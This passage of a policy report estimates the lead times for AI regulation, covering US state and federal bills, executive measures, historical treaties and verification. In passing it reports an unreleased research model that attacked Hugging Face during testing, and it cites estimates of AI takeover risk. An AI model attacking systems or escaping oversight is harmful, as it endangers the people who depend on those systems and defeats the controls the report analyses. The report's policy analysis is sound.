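A table of laws leaves out the bills that failed. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's. It passed a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session, so the failure delayed the law by at least a year.

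Anyone estimating a lead time has to allow for such failures. If a legislature takes up a bill once a year and has a one-in-three chance of passing it each time, it will need three attempts on average, which adds two years to the time a successful bill takes. The true odds are hard to know. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes many state AI laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. The count includes bills on every AI subject, many of them near-copies that nobody expected to pass. A serious bill with strong sponsors should therefore have a better chance.

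### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a federal law on AI by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In early December, it had four main bills on frontier AI before it.

| Bill and sponsors | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Discussion draft, published 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; power to block a release |
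| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | New Senate bill | Government approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Introduced 23 July; Trahan is revising it | Risk plans, outside audits and incident reports; emergency orders to suspend a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Introduced 23 July; in committee | Developers keep the means to shut systems down; the government can order them to |

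The FRONTIER Act has the longest record of these bills. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. They therefore split most of it into 11 smaller bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July, and put the rules for frontier AI into the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined vote in December.

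Instead, Trahan and Obernolte began to disagree about the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Six months after the first draft, the bill was still in the adoption stage. Unless it passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee work, though they can reuse the text. The same applies to the Kill Switch Act.

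Individual legislators can move much faster than Congress. On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel", and he had a bill ready in under three months. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act went from an outline to a draft text in only 13 days. Drafting evidently accounts for little of the time Congress takes to pass a law.

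In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Under the act, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release, so the tests would cover research models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to stay in charge of research, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

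They say the bill's biggest problem is time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on the day it came out, those measures would have started in June 2028, a month after the end of the 18 months that Hinton relayed from Christiano. To have them in force by September 2027, when Hinton's own year ends, Congress would have had to pass the bill by March 2026.

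If Congress takes a year to pass the SAFE AI Act, the total lead time comes to 30 months, the figure used in the earlier examples. A year would be quick for Congress. The main US banking law passed after the financial crisis took 13 months from the Treasury's proposal to the president's signature, even though the president's party had large majorities in both houses. In January 2027, Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain for that reason.

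The early emergency power would make the wait less dangerous, but to use it the secretary would first have to know that a model was dangerous. If the testing starts 18 months after the emergency power, the government would until then depend on voluntary reviews, reports to California and whatever companies choose to disclose. Those sources might be enough for a released model, which outsiders can examine, but would work less well for a model that a company used only for its own research.

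The choice between federal and state rules also affects the lead time. A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. If it preempted California's rules at once but applied its own duties 18 months later, developers would have fewer obligations for those 18 months. The June draft would have preempted state rules on AI development for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia as saying of that period, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

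This danger has shrunk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under Trahan's revision of 19 November, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The SAFE and MONITOR bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposed SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

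### Writing the detailed rules

The AI Kill Switch Act would set a much tighter timetable, requiring the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before 3 January. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million the year before. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

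Ninety days is very little time for a US agency to make a rule. Agencies usually give the public about 60 days to comment on a significant rule, and normally have to wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. Those two periods fill the 90 days, leaving no time to write the rule or read the comments. The department could issue a temporary rule and take comments afterwards, but a company might challenge that shortcut in court.

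In practice, agencies take far longer. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average to complete. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly fourteen. The sample was small and included rules that had no deadline.

A deadline in the law doesn't guarantee speed either. In March 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report cyberattacks. The agency had two years to publish a draft and another 18 months to finish the rules. It published the draft in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The Kill Switch Act would give the same department a similar subject to regulate and one-fourteenth of the time.

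The SAFE AI Act would rely on CAISI, which already exists but has no formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June draft would have given it that authorisation and allowed it $100 million a year until 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. CAISI would then have to hire people able to test frontier models. If CAISI took even half as long to set its standards as the agencies in the 2009 sample, the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin before developers knew which standards they had to meet.

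Some bills avoid this stage by putting details into the law itself, but then the details are hard to change. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in autumn 2025, would cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would have to vote again each time the definition was adjusted for better training methods. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing, but that period has not begun more than a year after the bill was introduced.

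Even a law that takes effect in time may not cover the danger that prompted it. The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. That attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Unless Congress changes those definitions, the law might not apply to a similar attack.

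### Executive action

The president can act without waiting for Congress. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor and a review by the board of directors. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

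CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates with them. By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance. That would be four months after the signing, a third of the time California needed for SB 53.

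The companies could agree quickly because they gave up little. By 31 December each company only has to hire an auditor, not finish an audit, and the auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, and they face no legal penalty for missing a date. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord may still lead to better controls in 2027 than any bill could, but it doesn't end the lead time for binding rules, because a company can leave whenever it likes.

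The government has also compelled a developer to act, much faster than any of the bills would. In June 2026, it used US export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports, using the company's dates, that Anthropic cut off access to two models on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Officials did not need a new law because Congress had given them power over exports long before.

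The episode shows that a government can stop a released model at short notice if an existing law happens to fit. Export law concerns who may receive a technology, so the episode does not show that the government can make a developer test its models. Officials also have to interpret older powers broadly to use them this way, and a court may decide that they have exceeded those powers. The next president can withdraw an executive measure just as quickly, as Trump did in January 2025 with the October 2023 reporting rule.

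A new law could even slow this kind of intervention. In October, Anthropic was offering legislators its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to CNA, the draft forbids any other department or official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These conditions would protect companies from arbitrary orders, a protection Anthropic has reason to want after June, but they would also require a court hearing before a model found to be dangerous could be stopped.

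### How governments have acted in days or months

Governments have sometimes acted far faster than the timetables above. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, issued binding guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines came 23 months after the call for a halt, about as long as New York's RAISE Act took, but researchers had largely respected the halt until then.

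The NIH could impose the guidelines without Congress because it paid for much of the research and could make compliance a condition of its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. In 1977 and 1978, Congress debated bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none. AI companies resemble the companies that the guidelines did not bind, since they raise their money from investors and customers.

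In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took 13 days to pass a bank rescue law. On 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to buy troubled assets from banks. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices fell steeply, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. Treasury officials had already sketched a rescue plan in April, months before the crisis peaked. The law gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to spend on banks that badly needed help, and most of those banks had no reason to resist it.

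Regulating the same banks took years. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, passed in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Its Volcker Rule restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Regulators finished writing the rule in December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply, almost seven years after the crisis. Bank regulation is the closer comparison for AI, because legislators want to restrict companies that have the money and lawyers to contest the details.

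In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, and the US Congress passed $2.2 trillion in economic aid eight days after Senate Republicans published their first version of the bill. British ministers imposed England's first lockdown under an older law, a 1984 public health act that Parliament had amended in 2008 to prepare for epidemics.

In 2008 and 2020, legislators acted after the harm had become obvious, and existing agencies could carry out the measures immediately. The laws mostly handed out money or relied on powers that officials already had. An AI disaster might produce the same urgency, and Congress could probably pass a law within a week or two that lets the commerce secretary halt models, but it couldn't create a staff of experienced evaluators in that time.

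### How far AI moves during a lead time

To compare these periods with the pace of AI, divide the delay by the doubling time of METR's time horizon:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In 18 months, the horizon grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months, or about sixfold if it doubles every seven months, the older estimate.

| Delay | Example | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
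|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Rules under the Kill Switch Act, after enactment | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | SB 53 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI Act, after enactment | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 22 months | RAISE Act | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| 36 months | Preemption in the June draft | 512-fold | 35-fold |

The 45-fold growth in the fourth row has a precedent. When the European Parliament added its duties for general-purpose models in June 2023, the best model was GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 3 hours, 45 times as long. The 512-fold figure is much less trustworthy, because nobody knows whether the horizon can keep doubling every four months for three years.

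The assumed doubling time can determine whether a law takes effect before a danger begins. Suppose a particular danger begins when models can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, and the best model can do 16-hour tasks on the day the president signs the SAFE AI Act. If task length doubles every four months, models reach a working month after about 13.5 months, before most of the act applies. If it doubles every seven months, they take almost 24 months, and the act takes effect about six months before the danger begins.

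The weak part of this example is its assumption that danger begins at a certain task length. A model whose horizon is 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. Some harmful tasks are short, such as sending a working attack program to thousands of computers, and some long tasks are harmless, such as spending a month modernising an accounting system. A model's danger depends on what it can do in particular fields, who can use it, what safeguards its developer has built and how well defenders have prepared. Some of these can improve while a law is pending.

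Danger may also increase in jumps. A model may be harmless because it fails at one necessary step of an attack, and a successor whose horizon is only slightly longer may manage that step. In another field, the horizon could grow 23-fold without creating any new danger. The growth figures are therefore best read as a measure of how unfamiliar the regulated models will be to the people who wrote the law. If legislators draft a bill around the weaknesses of today's models, those weaknesses may no longer matter when it takes effect. A duty to test every new model before use would stay useful for longer, provided the testers can keep their tests up to date.

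## How long international agreements take

A government can enforce a law on AI only against developers within its reach. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, a Chinese company could still train the kind of model the act would block, and if it published the weights, Americans could download them. Many of the warnings therefore include calls for agreement between states, as Hinton's did in Dublin. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

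Governments also hesitate to restrict their own developers while rivals carry on. InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026) reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called this a prisoner's dilemma at a summit on military AI in February. According to Mint, critics of a pause in AI training doubt it could last, because the United States and China each fear falling behind. A treaty could ease that fear, but only if each government can tell whether the others are complying.

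### Negotiation, ratification and verification

The lead time of an international rule has several parts. Governments negotiate a text, and then enough of them have to ratify it. In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If governments don't trust one another, they also need ways to verify compliance, such as inspectors, sensors and compulsory reports. Finally, each state has to bind its own companies, which adds some of the lead time of a national rule.

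| Agreement | Talks began | Signing | Entry into force | Months of talks | Months from signing to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 | 16 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 34 | 20 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 | 51 |

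The starting dates make the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, look faster than it was. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the paper that identified the danger in June 1974. The protocol entered into force 174 months later, and its first limits on production applied six months after that. Most of the 174 months passed before governments were ready to negotiate limits. An estimate for AI therefore depends on whether governments today are where they were on ozone in 1974, when the danger had just been identified, or in 1986, when they were ready to negotiate.

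Verification explains much of the difference in how long the other treaties took. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years arguing about how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. By early 1963 the Western governments wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow three at most. That summer the negotiators left underground tests out and banned the rest, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. They then finished the text in only ten days. Because underground tests remained legal, both superpowers continued them for decades.

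The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, did need inspectors, but it could use those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. The two superpowers also both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Even so, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, seven weeks after the signing, helped to delay the US Senate's approval until March 1969. France and China stayed out until 1992. The inspections also had a serious gap, because they covered only the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, but the agency did not adopt stronger inspection rules until 1997.

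The Chemical Weapons Convention is closest to what an AI treaty would need, and it took by far the longest. Ordinary chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons, so negotiators had to find a way for foreign inspectors to enter private factories without exposing trade secrets. The convention could not enter into force until two years after signing, partly to leave time to set up an inspectorate. Governments ratified it so slowly that it took more than four years.

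Ozone negotiators had an easier job than AI negotiators would. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. The US environmental agency already had the legal power to limit production, so it could issue its rules before the protocol entered into force. A small number of companies also make frontier AI models, but they have no substitute that would let them give up those models without losing their business.

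The table is too optimistic because it includes only negotiations that ended in a treaty. Governments tried for more than six years to add inspections to the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban underground tests too, opened for signature in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first.

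### The atomic bomb, 1944–49

The early attempt to put atomic energy under international control is a good test of how much a forecast can help diplomacy. As with AI now, scientists told their government that it had a few years to reach an agreement. Their forecast can be compared with what happened, which isn't yet possible for today's AI forecasts.

In September 1944, ten months before the first atomic test, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his deputy, James Conant, wrote to Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war. They thought any nation with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years, and they proposed an international office with free access to laboratories and military sites in every country. In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck also estimated the American head start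 at three or four years.

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and he believed that the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the world's good uranium ore. His view reached James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him in May 1945 that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium.

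The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 50 months after the Franck group's report. The scientists' forecast was off by a few months and Groves's by about sixteen years. Soviet teams had found uranium in Germany and Eastern Europe, and spies had supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Official forecasts improved after Groves's, but on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

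In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to work out a plan for controlling atomic energy. In March, an American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and the plants able to make bomb material. They argued that inspectors alone could not keep up with national programmes, because governments would have strong reasons to cheat. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a version of this plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

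Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side would accept the risk of going first. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In May 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked.

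Lack of time does not explain the failure. The commission had 43 months before the Soviet test, nine months more than negotiators later needed to agree on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An accurate short forecast existed but did not produce an agreement. Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly probably weakened the effect of the accurate one, because an American leader who believed him had less reason to make concessions in 1946.

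But wider belief in the short forecast might not have helped either. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. A country that expects to catch up in four years has a reason to stall until then, especially if the proposed agreement would leave its rival with the only bombs in the meantime. Historians still disagree about whether any American offer could have persuaded Stalin. If the parties would reject any terms available to them, however early talks began, the lead time in the formula is infinite.

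In 1945, scientists wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race. Once the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon, it was too late to do that, and governments pursued narrower aims through the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What AI diplomacy has produced so far

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. That left 15 months. Of the treaties in the table, only the Montreal Protocol went from the start of talks to a signed text that quickly, and none entered into force within 15 months of the start of talks.

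No such agreement exists as the date arrives. One day short of a year after the first call, 22 political leaders issued a second, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They include the presidents of Finland and the European Commission and the heads of government of Norway, Germany, Canada and Australia. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and sets none of those thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

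The UN holds about one large meeting on AI governance a year. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Guterres first asked the General Assembly for rules on AI in 2017. His latest request would move the target from the end of 2026 to November 2027, with one Global Dialogue in between.

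Support for common principles on military AI has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a modest plan of action at earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. At the February summit in Spain, InfoCom reports, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. The list was not legally binding either. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

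Countries have signed one AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began negotiating its convention on AI in April 2022 and adopted it 25 months later. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. A year later it was still not in force because it lacked the required five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's members. Even in force, the convention would do little about the dangers described in the warnings. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and leaves each country much choice over how to apply it to private companies.

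The EU's leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. In Dublin they also discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, according to NTV. In February they could at most agree on what Europe wants from a treaty. That would be useful preparation, but the developers most relevant to the warnings are in the United States and China.

### Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials met once on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Yicai's *商务部* (2026). On 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026", according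 to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

It is unconfirmed whether that exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported beforehand that the two sides had scheduled it for the 27th. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that meeting seems to have been separate, since Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due in November when it was published on the 24th.

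Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Extending that principle to other weapons took two years, and the result is vaguer. At their Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced it on television the next day, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China's foreign ministry wrote more generally of keeping AI under human control and did not mention military systems.

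Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The remark is a change of position for Trump, who had rejected international regulation of AI, but it hasn't yet started a negotiation that could be timed. The two men are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

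The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agenda. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, the channel would let the first government explain that it had not ordered an attack. Such links can be quick to build. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working ten weeks later. But that was a teleprinter line between two capitals, and its users could decide what was urgent.

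An AI incident channel needs more preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff. American companies report critical incidents to California under SB 53, but the federal bill that would require such reports has stalled in the House. The time needed to set up an international channel can therefore depend on how long national legislation takes. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state media commentary, lists similar unsettled points for the November session, including what counts as a major risk, how soon a government must report an incident and what happens if it doesn't.

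Few specialists expect much more than this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA reports that he told a panel China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

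That resembles the Soviet position in 1946, when the country that was behind had a reason to wait. In another respect the situation is more like 1963, because both countries already have capable AI developers and both could suffer from a system that nobody controls. The test ban came after each side had its own weapons and a recent scare, and negotiators had found something they could check from a distance. Nobody has yet settled what negotiators could check in this way for AI.

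### How long it would take to build verification

Frontier models need large data centres, which satellites can find and which use conspicuous amounts of electricity. But finding a data centre does not show what its chips are being used for. The same data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. Inspectors would need some way to check this use without copying the model's weights or learning the company's secrets.

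Published assessments are clearer about what is still needed to verify an AI treaty than about how long it would take to develop. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), AI policy researcher Mauricio Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control treaties. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and building a partial verification system that governments could complete quickly once they had the will. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker and colleagues published in 2025, describes six approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It concludes that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies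 had yet to be built or tested under attack.

Earlier inspectorates offer a rough guide to how long an AI inspectorate would take to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded 43 months after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention began inspections in June 1997, 52 months after preparations started, partly because ratification was slow. After three decades, the worldwide sensor network for the comprehensive nuclear test ban is still only about 90% complete. These bodies mostly used known instruments, but an AI inspectorate would first have to develop some of its own. However, it would have far fewer sites to watch than the chemical inspectors had.

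A treaty would have to cover existing chips, through inspectors or attached devices, even if new chips had security features. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the chips already in use when the new ones went on sale would provide only an eighth of total computing power 30 months later. But they could still train any model they could train before, and better training methods would let them train stronger ones.

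Governments can save time by developing verification while they negotiate. Suppose, with invented figures, that talks take 12 months, ratification another 12 and a working verification system 30. If governments do these one after another, the agreement takes 54 months, so a start in December 2026 leads to a working agreement in June 2031. If they begin everything at once, the slowest part sets the pace:

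lead time = the longer of (negotiation + ratification) and (building verification)

That would take 30 months, finishing in June 2029. Finishing two years sooner costs only the money spent on research that might prove unnecessary. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, a period that ends in November 2029. The faster schedule would finish five months before then, and the slower one 19 months after.

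A narrower treaty could come sooner, as the test ban did when its negotiators gave up on banning underground explosions. Governments could probably use satellites, power records and inspections to check a limit on data centre size before they could check what each chip is computing. Such a limit would slow the largest training runs but do less to stop AI systems from improving their successors inside a data centre of permitted size.

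## When politics makes legislation possible

The lead time starts when a government decides to act, and a government can go for years without being willing to. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why Washington takes up some subjects and ignores others for decades. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he spent four years interviewing people in and around the federal government, mostly about health and transport. He concluded that a law becomes possible when three things coincide:

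- Policymakers recognise a problem, and no longer see it as a condition people have to live with.
- Specialists have worked out a proposal that looks feasible and affordable.
- The politics are favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and organised interests.

Kingdon called these "streams" because each develops largely on its own. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 model of organisations in which solutions can exist before anyone has a problem for them to solve. A legislator who has wanted an AI agency for years may present a hacking incident as the reason to create one. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They need a proposal ready, because policymakers may move on to another subject before anyone can write one.

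Kingdon called the moment when all three coincide a policy window, which this report calls a political opening. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists a new problem, a change of government and a shift in the national mood as possible causes, and the dates of some of these are known in advance. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, Kingdon thought openings end quickly because people feel they have dealt with the issue, or they fail to get action, or the events that alarmed them pass.

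Kingdon's theory is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. He was mainly explaining how subjects reach the agenda, and many that reach it never become law. Openings are also easiest to recognise after a law has passed, and the theory doesn't give the odds that a law will pass.

### Accidents and public attention

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how accidents and natural disasters affect the agenda. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Their effects depended partly on whether an organised group of specialists was already pressing for change.

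The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how much preparation helps. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and 17 months later the president signed the Oil Pollution Act, which had passed both houses without a dissenting vote. By contrast, after hurricanes, members of Congress tended to talk about relief payments, because few specialists were lobbying them about prevention.

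Anthony Downs, an economist, described in 1972 how public attention rises and falls. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who assume that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People realise what a solution would cost them.
4. Interest declines.
5. The issue enters what Cahn quotes Downs as calling "a twilight realm of lesser attention".

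Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested part of this on the US government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They found that the government mostly creates and reorganises agencies during or immediately after the peak of public concern. Someone who starts drafting legislation at the peak may therefore finish too late.

Even a terrible event may not lead to a law. In December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at a primary school in Connecticut. Within days, The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quoted the political scientist Danny Hayes, who expected news coverage to surge and then fade, as it had after earlier shootings. Four months later, 54 senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, six fewer than needed, although polls showed overwhelming public support.

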